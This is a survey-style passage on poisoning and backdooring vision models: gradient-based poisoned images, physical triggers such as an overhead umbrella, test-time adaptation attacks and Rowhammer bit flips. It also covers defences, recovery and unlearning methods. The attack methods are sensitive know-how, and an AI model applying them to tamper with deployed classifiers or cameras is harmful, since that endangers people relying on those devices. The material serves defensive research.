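Poisoned images had generally caused only modest losses of accuracy in deep networks before a study by Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, published in its final form in December 2025. The study reduced an image classifier to random guessing with poisoned images that made up 1% of each training batch. Its method first calculates a malicious gradient and then searches for images that produce it.

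In these tests, the attacker knows the model's current weights, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the rule for combining gradients. The attacker doesn't see the honest images in the batch, but estimates their gradient from a separate set of similar images. At every training step, the attacker prepares new poisoned images for the current weights and adds them to the batch. These images must have valid pixel values and labels, but can look like anything.

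Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi tried three malicious gradients. One reverses the average gradient. Another makes the average perpendicular to the honest gradient, so that training stalls. The third, "A Little Is Enough", is

malicious gradient = g − zσ

where g is the estimated honest gradient, σ holds the standard deviation of each of its entries, and z sets the size of the shift. A formula kept z small in the federated comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but here the attacker searches for the z that moves the combined gradient furthest.

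The experiments used a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 four times in each setting. The optimisers were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, and Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. The table gives results for the "A Little Is Enough" attack, with the Multi-Krum defence set to tolerate 10% malicious contributions.

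| Training method | Attacker sends gradients | Attacker sends images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, plain average | 10.2% accuracy at a poison rate of 1% | Three of four runs collapsed at 1% |
| Adam, plain average | 10.2% at 1% | 66.3% at 1% and 62.1% at 20%, compared with 67.1% without an attack |
| SGD, Multi-Krum | 41.7% at 1% and 15.0% at 5% | Severe loss of accuracy at 5% |

Random guessing would give 10%. Images were clearly the weaker attack, and their effect depended heavily on the optimiser. Under Adam, the poisoned images mostly slowed training. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the network needed 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of four. The other two malicious gradients, once turned into images, only slowed training slightly at a rate of 1%, even under SGD.

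Multi-Krum did not filter out the most harmful images. It accepted more than 90% of those based on "A Little Is Enough" at poison rates of 1% and 5%, but almost none of those based on gradient reversal. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi also attacked a small vision transformer trained with Adam. Gradient reversal and the perpendicular gradient could ruin the model, but only at higher poison rates, and "A Little Is Enough" only slowed its training.

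Forcing the poisoned images to stay close to real photographs weakened the attack. Early stopping, in which the developer keeps the version of the model that scored best during training, also weakened it.

The 1% figure assumes that the attacker makes new images at every training step, so it doesn't mean that adding 500 poisoned images once to a dataset of 50,000 would be enough. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call this threat model impractical for now. A hacked camera in federated learning receives the current weights each round, but an attacker who fully controls it would do better to send malicious gradients directly. The method seems most relevant to a system that checks whether updates come from valid images but lets clients change those images between rounds.

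### Object detectors and physical triggers

A patch pasted into a file always has the same size and position, but an object in front of a camera can appear at different sizes and positions. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for DETR, the transformer-based object detector. They first trained it to label every object "person" when a patch appeared in the top-left corner. The attack succeeded on 85.2% of objects when the patch was in that corner, but on only 4.5% on average across positions in the image.

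They then pasted photographs of a mug, taken from many angles, into training images at varying sizes and positions. This raised the average across positions to 82.6%. The attacker in this study controls the whole training process, and the test images also contained a pasted mug, so the result doesn't show how well a real mug on a table would work.

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) filmed their trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead. Their attacker changes only the annotations, as a dishonest labelling contractor might. They searched COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, for people under umbrellas, and either relabelled those people "stop sign" or deleted their labels in 1,779 of 118,287 images.

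The table compares these attacks with a traffic-sign attack from *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026). It gives accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places boxes more accurately and makes fewer false detections. *BadDet+* uses a stricter version of mAP, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

| Attack | Trigger | Poison rate | Clean mAP before and after | Attack success rate |
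|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: person vanishes, YOLOv8 | Umbrella overhead, filmed | 1.5% | 67.7, 67.8 | 98.8% with a steady pose, 95.9% with changing poses |
| Liu and colleagues: objects become "person", DETR | Mug, pasted in | 30% | 72.2, 70.2 | 84.7% in one position, 82.6% across positions |
| Liu and colleagues: objects vanish, DETR | Mug, pasted in | 70% | 72.2, 71.1 | 97.7% in one position, 90.6% across positions |
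| Dunnett and colleagues: signs vanish, YOLOv5 | Blue square | 50%, plus an altered loss | 60.9, 57.2 | 93.0% pasted in, 65.6% on physical signs |

The umbrella result is the most worrying for a camera company, because the poison rate is low and the attacker doesn't tamper with any image or the training code. The attack worked at distances up to 17 metres and in lighting from indoor to strong sun. But the nine videos total less than five minutes at 60 frames per second, and the three with changing poses used only two people and two umbrellas. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so thousands of frames are much weaker evidence than thousands of separate scenes. Zhao and colleagues also found that the attack became unreliable when fewer than about 0.9% of the images were poisoned.

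Dunnett and colleagues are much more sceptical about attacks that change only the data. They deleted the labels of traffic signs carrying a small blue square, without altering the training loss. Pasted squares then hid 94% of signs from DINO, a transformer detector, but only 4% from Faster R-CNN, an older convolutional one. On real signs with physical squares, the figures were 70% and 0.5%. Where the attack failed, poisoning a larger share of the training images did not fix it without badly reducing accuracy on clean images. To get consistent results, they added a term to the loss that penalises the detector for recognising an object that carries the trigger, which requires control over the training code.

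The two findings don't necessarily conflict. An umbrella is large and changes the whole appearance of the scene, while the square was only about a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side. Zhao and colleagues also attacked only people and umbrellas and tested only YOLO models. A data-only attack on a detector can evidently work very well or almost not at all, depending on the trigger and the network.

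Dunnett and colleagues also found that the usual success rate can overstate an attack's effect, because a detector can draw two boxes around the same object, one with the attacker's label and one with the correct label. In one test on Faster R-CNN, an earlier attack produced the attacker's label for 99.5% of triggered objects, but the detector still found the true class for 44.7% of them. A doorstep camera that alerts on people would still raise the alarm if it reported both "animal" and "person".

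Clothes can serve as triggers too. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used a T-shirt bought online to hide its wearer from detectors, and tested it in 19 videos. When the victim fine-tuned a poisoned pre-trained model, the attack's average success rate against one detector was still 78%. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) tested a trigger designed for clothing, whose success rate rose from 57.5% at a poison rate of 1% to 85.0% at 5%, but only to 90.0% at 50%.

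### Devices that learn from their own images

When a camera keeps learning from labels its owner corrects, an outsider has to get wrong labels past the owner to poison it. Test-time adaptation removes that obstacle because the model adjusts to incoming images without labels.

Tent, a widely used method, updates the batch-normalisation layers so that the model becomes more confident in its predictions. It computes the layers' averages from the current batch, so a few odd images affect how the model processes all the others. If a batch contains 60 honest frames that average 0.5 for some feature and four malicious frames with a value of 8.5, the batch average becomes (60 × 0.5 + 4 × 8.5)/64 = 1.0. An honest frame with a value of 0.8 was above average and is now below it, so its normalised value changes from positive to negative. One defence, MedBN, uses the median instead of the mean, and four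 frames in 64 can barely shift the median.

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes two earlier attacks. One took over Tent-like methods with a small fraction of malicious images per batch, and the other prepared the images on a substitute model. Most such attacks lower overall accuracy, but the one in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) is meant to change the predictions for chosen images while staying hard to notice.

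In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the attacker replaces between 0% and 100% of the images in each batch of 64. The attack was strong enough to reduce a substitute model's accuracy to nearly 0% when every image was malicious. On its own, this is weak evidence of poisoning, because a model that never learns from the images might also misclassify them. Stronger evidence would be lower accuracy on the honest images in the same batch and in later batches.

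This attacker also edits image files, which a passer-by can't do. But a person who stands in front of a camera for a minute can fill hundreds of consecutive frames, a much larger share of a batch than the four in the example. Finding out which difference matters more would require tests with staged scenes on a real learning camera.

### What a validation set reveals

Developers usually check a model on a validation set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. This check measures accuracy on ordinary images, which an availability attack lowers. With 2,000 images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. In tests by Khan and Abusaqer, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by seven points, roughly ten times that standard error.

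A backdoor can pass this check. When Khan and Abusaqer planted one in the same classifier at a poison rate of 5%, the classifier got one more of the 2,000 digits right than before, and the attack success rate was 98.6%. Gradient matching is even harder to notice this way because it affects a single image that the developer has probably never seen.

Even an availability attack can go unnoticed if the developer doesn't know what accuracy to expect. The validation labels must also be trustworthy. If a company sets aside part of a poisoned collection for validation, some of those images may show people with yellow squares and the label "empty". Validation would then count the backdoored model's "empty" predictions for those images as correct.

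The umbrella attack is unusual because its trigger appears in ordinary photographs. If COCO's 5,000 validation images contain it as often as the training images, about 75 of them should set off the backdoor. Yet mAP fell by at most 0.9 points. The score averages over 80 kinds of object, so a loss of eight points on people alone would lower it by only 0.1. A company could catch this attack by separately measuring how often the detector finds people under umbrellas, but if it didn't think to run that test, its customers might discover the problem in ordinary use.

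### Filtering and trigger detection

A developer can try to remove poisoned images before training. Wrong labels are the easiest to find, because a second person can check them. At a poison rate of 1.5%, a random sample of 300 images has about a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned image. The checker may still mistake a missing box around a person for a careless labeling error.

Checking labels doesn't help against gradient matching, because every label is correct. Many automatic filters flag images whose internal features are unusual for their class. Geiping and colleagues found that the features of their poisoned images were distributed much like those of clean ones, so such filters did little better than random guessing.

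Differentially private training did weaken their attack, but reducing its success rate below 15% cost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Other defences look for the trigger while the model is running. Detector Cleanse blends pieces of other objects into each detected box and measures how the model's confidence spreads across the classes. A strong trigger should keep the confidence more concentrated than it would be for a clean object or, if the trigger makes objects vanish, more spread out. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 30 images for each of their two umbrella attacks. It flagged five images (16.7%) for the attack that misclassifies people and one (3.3%) for the attack that makes them vanish. They suggest that the added pieces disturb the relation between person and umbrella, so the trigger stops working and the unusual confidence pattern disappears.

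Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, didn't help either, as they showed no suspicious hot spot on the umbrella or the person. Zhao and colleagues also argue that DJANGO, which searches for a small pattern that would activate a backdoor, must fail because their trigger isn't a pattern. That is plausible, but they give no test results.

Dunnett and colleagues describe a newer method, TRACE, which relies on a detector's confidence in a triggered object staying unusually steady when the background changes. They did not test it against their own attack.

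*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) points out that researchers have evaluated most backdoor defences only on full-precision models, and tests five defences on eight-bit and simulated four-bit models as well. If a backdoor survives quantisation but the defence no longer detects it, a company could scan the quantised model for an edge device, find nothing and ship the backdoor on every camera.

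## Experiments on recovering a model after poisoned training

Suppose the doorstep-camera company saves the global model every 100 rounds and discovers at round 2,000 that some cameras are malicious. If it knew that the attack began at round 1,450, it could return to the checkpoint from round 1,400 and lose 600 rounds of work, but it usually doesn't know. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that detection methods need many updates before they can confidently flag a client, and by then the client has often poisoned the model already. Testing the checkpoints may not show which ones are poisoned, because a backdoored checkpoint can have normal accuracy on clean data and the company may not know the trigger.

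To roll back, the company has to guess when the attack began. A checkpoint that is too late may keep the backdoor, and one that is too early discards good training. Retraining from scratch without the malicious cameras avoids the guess, but every honest camera has to take part in all 2,000 rounds again. Reconstruction repeats the training mostly on the server, using updates stored the first time. Unlearning starts from the poisoned model and tries to remove the malicious contribution. These last three methods don't require the date of the attack, but they do require a list of the malicious clients or images, which may be incomplete.

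### Rebuilding a model from stored updates

FedRecover is a reconstruction method in which the server stores the global model and every client's update in each round of normal training. After detecting the malicious clients, the server drops them, returns to the initial model, and runs the training again.

The simplest way to do this would be to reapply the honest clients' stored updates. Cao and colleagues tried it and got models that were nearly guessing at random. Each stored update is a gradient computed at the poisoned model of that round, and the recovered model has different weights. FedRecover corrects for the difference:

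estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − original model)

Here H is the Hessian, which describes how the client's gradient changes as the weights change. For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, so the server approximates the product in the formula instead of computing H. It does this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, using a few recent examples of how the gradient changed.

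Suppose a model has a single weight, which was 1.2 in one round of the original training, when a camera sent a gradient of 0.9. When the server repeats this round during recovery, the weight is 1.0, and the server requests the camera's exact gradient, which is 0.5. The weight has changed by −0.2 and the gradient by −0.4, so H is −0.4 / −0.2 = 2. In a later round, the original weight was 1.0 and the stored gradient 0.5, but the recovered weight is 0.6. The server estimates the gradient as 0.5 + 2 × (0.6 − 1.0) = −0.3 without contacting the camera. The correction makes the gradient negative, so the update raises the weight instead of lowering it.

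In a deep network H keeps changing, so the estimates contain errors that can build up over many rounds. The server limits them by asking the honest clients for exact updates at certain points:

1. In the warm-up, all remaining clients compute exact updates for the first 20 rounds. This gives L-BFGS its first examples.
2. In periodic correction, they do so again every tenth round.
3. In abnormality fixing, the server asks a single client for an exact update whenever its estimated update contains an unusually large entry.
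4. In final tuning, all remaining clients compute exact updates for the last five rounds.

The main experiments on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, use these settings. Over 2,000 rounds, each client takes part in 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 exact rounds, plus any needed for abnormality fixing, so clients do about 11% of the work of retraining.

In one of these experiments, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor by attacking in every round, so no checkpoint after the start was clean. The server used the trimmed mean. FedRecover reduced the attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.01, with a test error of 0.07. Retraining from scratch gave the same two figures, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients on average.

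Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the test error on MNIST after an availability attack by 20 of the 100 clients.

| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 7% |
| No final tuning | 9% |
| No abnormality fixing | 26% |
| No periodic correction | 37% |
| Exact rounds only, no estimated updates | 61% |

In the version shown in the last row, the clients did almost the same amount of work as in the complete method, so the estimated updates must account for most of the recovery.

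### What the proof assumes

Cao and colleagues proved a limit on how far the recovered model can be from the retrained one. If ŵₜ is the recovered model after t rounds and wₜ the retrained model, then

‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖ ≤ rᵗ‖ŵ₀ − w₀‖ + ηM(1 − rᵗ)/(1 − r), with r = √(1 − ημ)

where η is the learning rate, M is the largest error in any estimated update, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. The first term shrinks to zero as training continues. With a small learning rate, the second levels off at about 2M/μ, so accurate estimates produce nearly the same model as retraining.

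The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It also assumes plain averaging, a small enough learning rate, a finite M, no abnormality fixing, and the detection of every malicious client. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for neural networks. The evidence for FedRecover on vision models is therefore experimental, and the image experiments used only small greyscale pictures.

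These experiments also covered imperfect detection. A malicious client that escapes detection can attack only in rounds when the server asks clients for exact updates, because in other rounds the server estimates them from the stored history. After the availability attack, FedRecover produced a model about as accurate as a retrained one, except when the server used plain averaging and missed at least 40% of the attackers. In another test, the remaining backdoor attackers scaled up their updates to compensate for the attackers the server had removed, but the attack success rate stayed low.

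### Costs for the server

FedRecover moves much of the burden from the clients to the server. Cao and colleagues estimate that with a million clients each taking part in 100 rounds, the server would need about 100 terabytes of storage for ResNet-20, a very small network.

The stored updates are also a privacy risk because an attacker could use them for gradient inversion. Cao and colleagues concede that someone who breaks into the server after training could exploit them. Ordinary secure aggregation would prevent the server from storing these individual updates, so a company that uses it to protect its customers' images could not use FedRecover in its original form.

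A simpler option is to fine-tune the poisoned model on clean images held by the server. On MNIST, fine-tuning needed about 1,000 images to match FedRecover, and it did much worse when the server's images had a different mix of classes from the clients' images. The doorstep-camera company has images from central training, so it could try fine-tuning first if those images are clean and resemble what the cameras record.

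### Storing less and protecting the history

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a method that recovers a model without going all the way back to the start of training. The server keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, within those rounds, the 70% of clients whose updates are closest in direction to the combined update. It therefore stores 42% of what FedRecover stores.

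After detection, Crab picks the latest stored model on which the malicious clients had little influence, by default at most 30% of the honest clients' influence. The honest clients then train from that model, and the server rescales each new update to the length of the corresponding stored one. Crab takes this rescaling from FedEraser, an earlier method that stores updates at fixed intervals.

In tests with 20 clients and 40 rounds, Crab went back to rounds 5–7 when 10% of the clients were malicious and to round 2 or 3 when half were. Rollback therefore saved only a few rounds, and most of the saving came from repeating fewer rounds. With half the clients planting a backdoor, Crab raised accuracy on MNIST from 46.7% to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. The attack success rate fell to around 10%, roughly what a clean model would score in this test, because about a tenth of the test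 images belonged to the attacker's target class.

Crab's measure of influence can miss the harm done by a client that sends reversed gradients. The client's updates point away from the combined update, so the server probably won't store them. Crab then counts the client's influence as zero, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign that it did negligible harm. But the reversed updates were part of the average and did slow or damage the training.

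The proof is also weaker than the word "certified" implies. It bounds the distance between Crab's recovered model and a retrained model by adding the limits on how far each can move from the rollback point, where both are assumed to start. This bound grows with the number of rounds, and it can't rule out poison that was already in the model at the rollback point.

The recovery scheme in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* applies FedRecover's method to windows of ten rounds. At the end of each window, the server checks whether any clients behaved inconsistently. If it finds some, it rebuilds that window without them, asking the remaining clients for exact updates in the first two rounds, the last two, and every third round. The short windows limit how much training an attack can spoil, as long as the server catches it within the window. If the server misses it, the next window starts from the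 poisoned model.

On MNIST, the scheme brought accuracy back to 80–90%, while the unrepaired model stayed at 10–20%. It took 20–74% less computing time than retraining. The largest of these savings is slightly less than a fourfold reduction, although the abstract claims at least a 20-fold reduction. Clients skipped only 11–38% of the rounds, compared with 88% in the FedRecover experiment. A ten-round window leaves few rounds to estimate once the server has collected the exact ones.

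*PDLRecover* addresses the privacy problem for devices that train together without a server. It uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them. For example, a camera can hide the number 5 in the line f(x) = 5 + 3x and give three neighbours the values f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. Any two neighbours can combine their values to draw the line and read off f(0) = 5, but one alone can't. Devices can also add shares from several cameras, so the group can recover the sum of the model updates without seeing any single one.

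In tests with 200 clients, 10 to 60 of them malicious, PDLRecover reached about 91% accuracy on two sets of greyscale images. Retraining reached about 93% and took roughly one and a half times as long. The attackers planted a backdoor, but the experiments measured accuracy and running time rather than attack success, so they don't show that the backdoor was removed. The correctness argument also depends on being able to compute the L-BFGS estimate separately on each share and add up the results. This generally doesn't work with more than one weight, so the combined result may differ from what a server with all the data would calculate.

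### Repairing the poisoned model directly

Some methods keep the poisoned model and remove the malicious contribution from it. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) does this by setting selected weights to zero, and requires only the updates from the last round before the repair.

The server averages the honest clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models. It then scores each weight by squaring the difference between the two averages and multiplying the result by the size of that weight in the global model. If a weight averages 0.2 among honest clients and 0.9 among malicious ones, and is 0.4 in the global model, its score is 0.49 × 0.4, or about 0.2. A weight with nearly equal averages in the two groups scores close to zero. The server sets the highest-scoring weights in each convolutional or fully connected layer to zero, and the honest clients then train for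 a few more rounds to repair the damage.

Romandini and colleagues tested FedUP on a backdoored ResNet-18 that 5 to 20 clients had trained on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, and clean accuracy dropped by at most two percentage points. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining. NoT, a simpler method that flips the sign of the first layer's weights, took 5 to 20 rounds and didn't always restore the original accuracy.

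FedUP depends on a correct list of malicious clients and on an honest majority. In the experiments, the attackers were still attacking in the round when the server detected them. If an attacker plants a backdoor and then behaves normally, the last round may contain no conflict for FedUP to find. Romandini and colleagues report results for the pruning percentage that worked best in each setting, although a range of nearby values gave similar results. An operator who doesn't know the trigger could not choose the percentage by measuring attack success.

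The server can also mistakenly flag an honest client as malicious. When FedUP removed one honest client's contribution, it did little harm, and the model regained its accuracy within two to five rounds.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, in which the server keeps the malicious clients' updates from the last ten rounds. The server averages these updates, then uses a small clean dataset to adjust the average so that it would damage the model as much as possible. It subtracts the adjusted average from the model for about ten rounds while honest clients continue training. The honest clients then train without the subtraction.

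The table gives their comparison on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious.

| Method | Accuracy after availability attack | Attack success rate after backdoor | Clean accuracy after backdoor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744–790 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338–376 s |
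| Retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

Retraining gave the best model in every column, and FedRecover took almost twice as long. The 88% saving that Cao and colleagues found is consistent with this, because they counted only the rounds in which clients had to work, while Zhao and colleagues measured total time, which presumably includes the server's estimates. The clients' work matters more when the clients are battery-powered cameras, but total time may matter more to a company that has had to withdraw its model.

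FAUN is faster largely because it runs 50 rounds instead of 200. At the measured rate, 50 rounds of retraining would take about 100 seconds, but the comparison doesn't include a retraining run of that length. FAUN also had access to clean images, which FedRecover and Crab don't require.

The sign in FAUN's published formula is also puzzling. A client's update is a gradient, and ordinary training subtracts it from the model, so the server would have to add a malicious update back to undo it. FAUN's formula subtracts it again, which moves the model towards the point that the server has just identified as the most damaging. Either the printed sign is wrong, or FAUN works by disrupting the poisoned model so badly that honest training can replace what the model had learned. In the second case, FAUN would resemble NoT more than a targeted removal.

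### Unlearning poisoned images

A company that collects images centrally needs to remove the influence of specific images, rather than of whole clients as in the federated methods. Machine unlearning tries to produce the model that training without certain examples would have produced, using less computation than retraining. One simple method, gradient ascent, updates the model to increase its loss on the unwanted examples.

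Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight practical unlearning methods in the best case, with every poisoned example identified. On image classifiers, they used the gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues and an availability attack called Gradient Canceling. In Gradient Canceling, the attacker chooses a bad model, then alters images so that the training gradients cancel out at that model and training can settle there.

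No unlearning method removed every kind of poison, even with a fairly large computing budget, and success depended on the attack and the task. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning currently has limited benefits over retraining. If the company has identified every poisoned image, it can remove their influence completely by retraining without them.

Gradient matching helps explain why unlearning is difficult. Gradient ascent on the labrador photographs from the otter example may weaken the attack, but it also makes the network worse at recognising labradors, because the photographs are correctly labelled. Fine-tuning on clean images can't correct a weight that no clean image uses, as with the first pixel that was black in every clean image.

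Pawelczyk and colleagues also propose a more sensitive test for leftover influence. They add random noise to some training images and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they compute how the model's loss changes with each pixel of the original image, and compare this gradient g with the recorded noise ξ:

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains no trace of the noise, I averages zero over many images, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 400 images, the average would then have a standard error of 0.05, so a value of 0.2 would be strong evidence that unlearning was incomplete. The test needs only one training run, whereas some earlier tests required hundreds of models.

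This test measures influence rather than harm. The noise hardly affects accuracy, so a model could fail the test and still behave well. The failures against gradient matching and Gradient Canceling matter more to a camera company, because those attacks change predictions.

### When some of the poison stays hidden

A company will rarely find every poisoned image. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) studies this problem. In its experiments, attackers had manipulated 1% of the training set, and retraining the model after removing 80% of the manipulated images did not undo the damage.

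If 1% of a 50,000-image training set is poisoned, 500 images are poisoned. If the company finds and deletes 400 of them, the remaining 100 still make up 0.2% of the data. Geiping and colleagues succeeded on ImageNet by altering 0.05%. Retraining on the remaining images teaches the new model the same backdoor, so retraining can fail badly when the list of poisoned images is incomplete, even though it works perfectly with a complete list.

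Selective synaptic dampening avoids this problem because it doesn't retrain. It estimates how much each weight matters for the identified poison and for the training data as a whole. If a weight matters 20 times more for the poison, for example, the method can shrink it to a twentieth of its value. Identifying a sample of the poisoned images can be enough, because the rest usually contain the same trigger and depend on many of the same weights. Goel and colleagues found that this method had some success against simple triggers even when they identified only a small part of the poison.

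*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) presents an improved version of this method that is less sensitive to outliers and automatically searches for how strongly to shrink the weights. In tests on small colour photographs, it removed 93.7% of the poison's effect on average, compared with 83.4% for the original method and 40.7% for retraining without the identified images. It also reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

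These successes are compatible with the negative results from Pawelczyk and colleagues. A patch that always looks the same probably relies on a fairly distinct group of weights, which dampening can find. Gradient matching has no visible trigger and works through features that the network also needs for ordinary images. *MUBox*, a 2025 benchmark of unlearning methods, also found that the methods' ability to remove poison varied greatly with the type of attack. Dampening needs samples of the poison, so an operator who has found a few images with yellow squares has good reason to try it, but one who knows only that something is wrong cannot use it.

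### Learning from an older model

A presentation at the 2026 Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference on computer vision in devices, described another approach, repairing a model by distillation from an older trusted version. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of, or in addition to, the image labels.

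This can help when the company can't find all the false labels. Suppose its new training set contains a picture of a person wearing a yellow square, labeled "empty". A model from before the attack might assign that picture a 93% probability of "person" and 2% of "empty". If the student learns only from these probabilities, the false label has no effect, and the picture teaches the student to ignore the square. Retraining on the original labels would instead teach it to associate the square with "empty".

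The result depends on the student's initial weights. A randomly initialized student has no backdoor to remove. If the company instead starts from the poisoned model to save time, and its images contain no yellow squares, the teacher never corrects the student's response to the trigger. The backdoor could then survive for the same reason it can survive fine-tuning.

Distillation also passes on the teacher's weaknesses. If the old model can't distinguish a fox from a cat, the student won't learn the difference from it, so the company needs reliable labels for anything the old model can't recognize. As with a rollback, the company also has to guess correctly that the old model predates the attack. If the teacher has the backdoor too, pictures with the trigger will pass it on to the student.

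Most of the experimental support comes from related methods. PDLRecover cites neural attention distillation, in which a trusted teacher network guides the fine-tuning of a backdoored student network on clean images. The teacher is usually a copy of the poisoned network that the defender has already fine-tuned, not an older release. Romandini and colleagues describe a federated method that subtracts the malicious clients' past updates and then uses distillation to restore accuracy. The clients do no further work, but the server needs extra data.

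Neither method tests whether last year's camera model can safely be used as the teacher for this year's. A direct test would plant several kinds of backdoor in a new model, distil an earlier release into it using a set of images that still includes some poisoned ones, and measure both clean accuracy and attack success on the quantised file that the cameras run.

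## Laboratory tests on weights stored in a device, and their repair

Even if a model was sound when it shipped, an attacker may be able to alter its weights in a camera's memory or storage. This is called weight tampering, and it requires no influence over training. Most laboratory work on it uses bit flips, where a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse.

### What one flipped bit does

An eight-bit signed weight is a whole number from −128 to 127. In the usual format, two's complement, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The device stores 5 as 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, or 4. Flipping the top bit instead gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123. If the quantisation step is 0.01, the first flip changes the weight from 0.05 to 0.04, and the second changes it from 0.05 to −1.23.

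A convolution uses the same weight at every position, so one bad weight distorts a feature across the whole image, and later layers build on the distorted feature. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) examined 1,000 bit flips chosen by a capable attacker in each of two networks. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of those in ResNet-18 changed the most significant bit, mostly in weights between −32 and 32. The flip turns a weight that contributed little into one close to the limit of the number format.

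### Chosen flips and random flips

The standard way to choose the bits, progressive bit search, dates from 2019. The attacker runs some test images through a copy of the network, uses the gradient to find the bit whose flip would raise the loss most, flips it in the copy, and searches again. Li and colleagues simulated this attack on an eight-bit ResNet-18, which has about 90 million bits. Ten flips lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, barely above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

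Random flips do far less damage, because only one bit in eight is a top bit and most top bits belong to weights that hardly affect the result. Li and colleagues cite a test in which 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Full-precision networks are more fragile, because a flip in the exponent of a floating-point weight can multiply it by an enormous factor.

Progressive bit search requires all the weights and some test images, which an attacker may not have. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only the network's architecture and part of its weights, and no images. The attack fills in the missing bits so that each weight is as close to zero as possible, since most weights are small. It then finds the filters with the largest weights relative to the filter's size and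 flips the top bits of those weights. This turns 120 into −8, for example, so the attack suppresses strong filters instead of enlarging small weights.

With 80% of the parameters recovered, 20 flips lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 from 69.84% to 8.1%. With only 60% recovered, accuracy was still about 50% after 20 flips and took 100 flips to fall to around 8%. The experiments ran on a desktop computer with ten different modules of DDR3, an older type of memory.

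### From simulated flips to real memory

A device's working memory (DRAM) holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. If a program reads one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly, neighbouring rows can lose charge faster and some of their bits can flip before the next refresh. This effect, Rowhammer, lets a program without special privileges change another program's data. It matters more for a phone that runs many apps from other companies than for a doorstep camera that runs only its maker's software, unless malware gets onto the camera.

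An attacker can flip only some bits this way. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* that only 0.036% of the cells in one stretch of memory were vulnerable, and that their positions differ from chip to chip. A backdoor that works in simulation may therefore be impossible to plant in real memory. When they changed the weights of a ResNet-20 as a BadNets attacker would, the backdoor required 172,891 flips and had a success rate of almost 100%. In real memory, they could make only 33 of those flips, and the success rate fell to 2.6%.

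The researchers then designed a backdoor for the memory they had, with at most one bit flip in each 4,096-byte block. Ten flips gave an attack success rate of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and reduced clean accuracy from 91.8% to 89.0%. The attacker knew every weight and had 128 test images.

Real memory also produces flips that the attacker didn't plan. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these flips in *ROBBIN*. They recorded which cells flip in a particular memory module, then placed each part of the model so that all the flips together would strengthen the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy too far. They tested this on a desktop computer with three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers, again with full knowledge of the model.

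The attack success rate was about 90% on every module for an eight-bit ResNet-20, and above 90% for the larger VGG-16. On the same modules, the method of Tol and colleagues reached only about 63% on VGG-16. But much of the attack's success came from the trigger alone, an optimised patch covering about a tenth of the image. Roy and colleagues report that the patch fooled an unaltered eight-bit ResNet-20 62% of the time. On the module where they made this comparison, the flips raised the rate to 95%.

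### An attack without the weights

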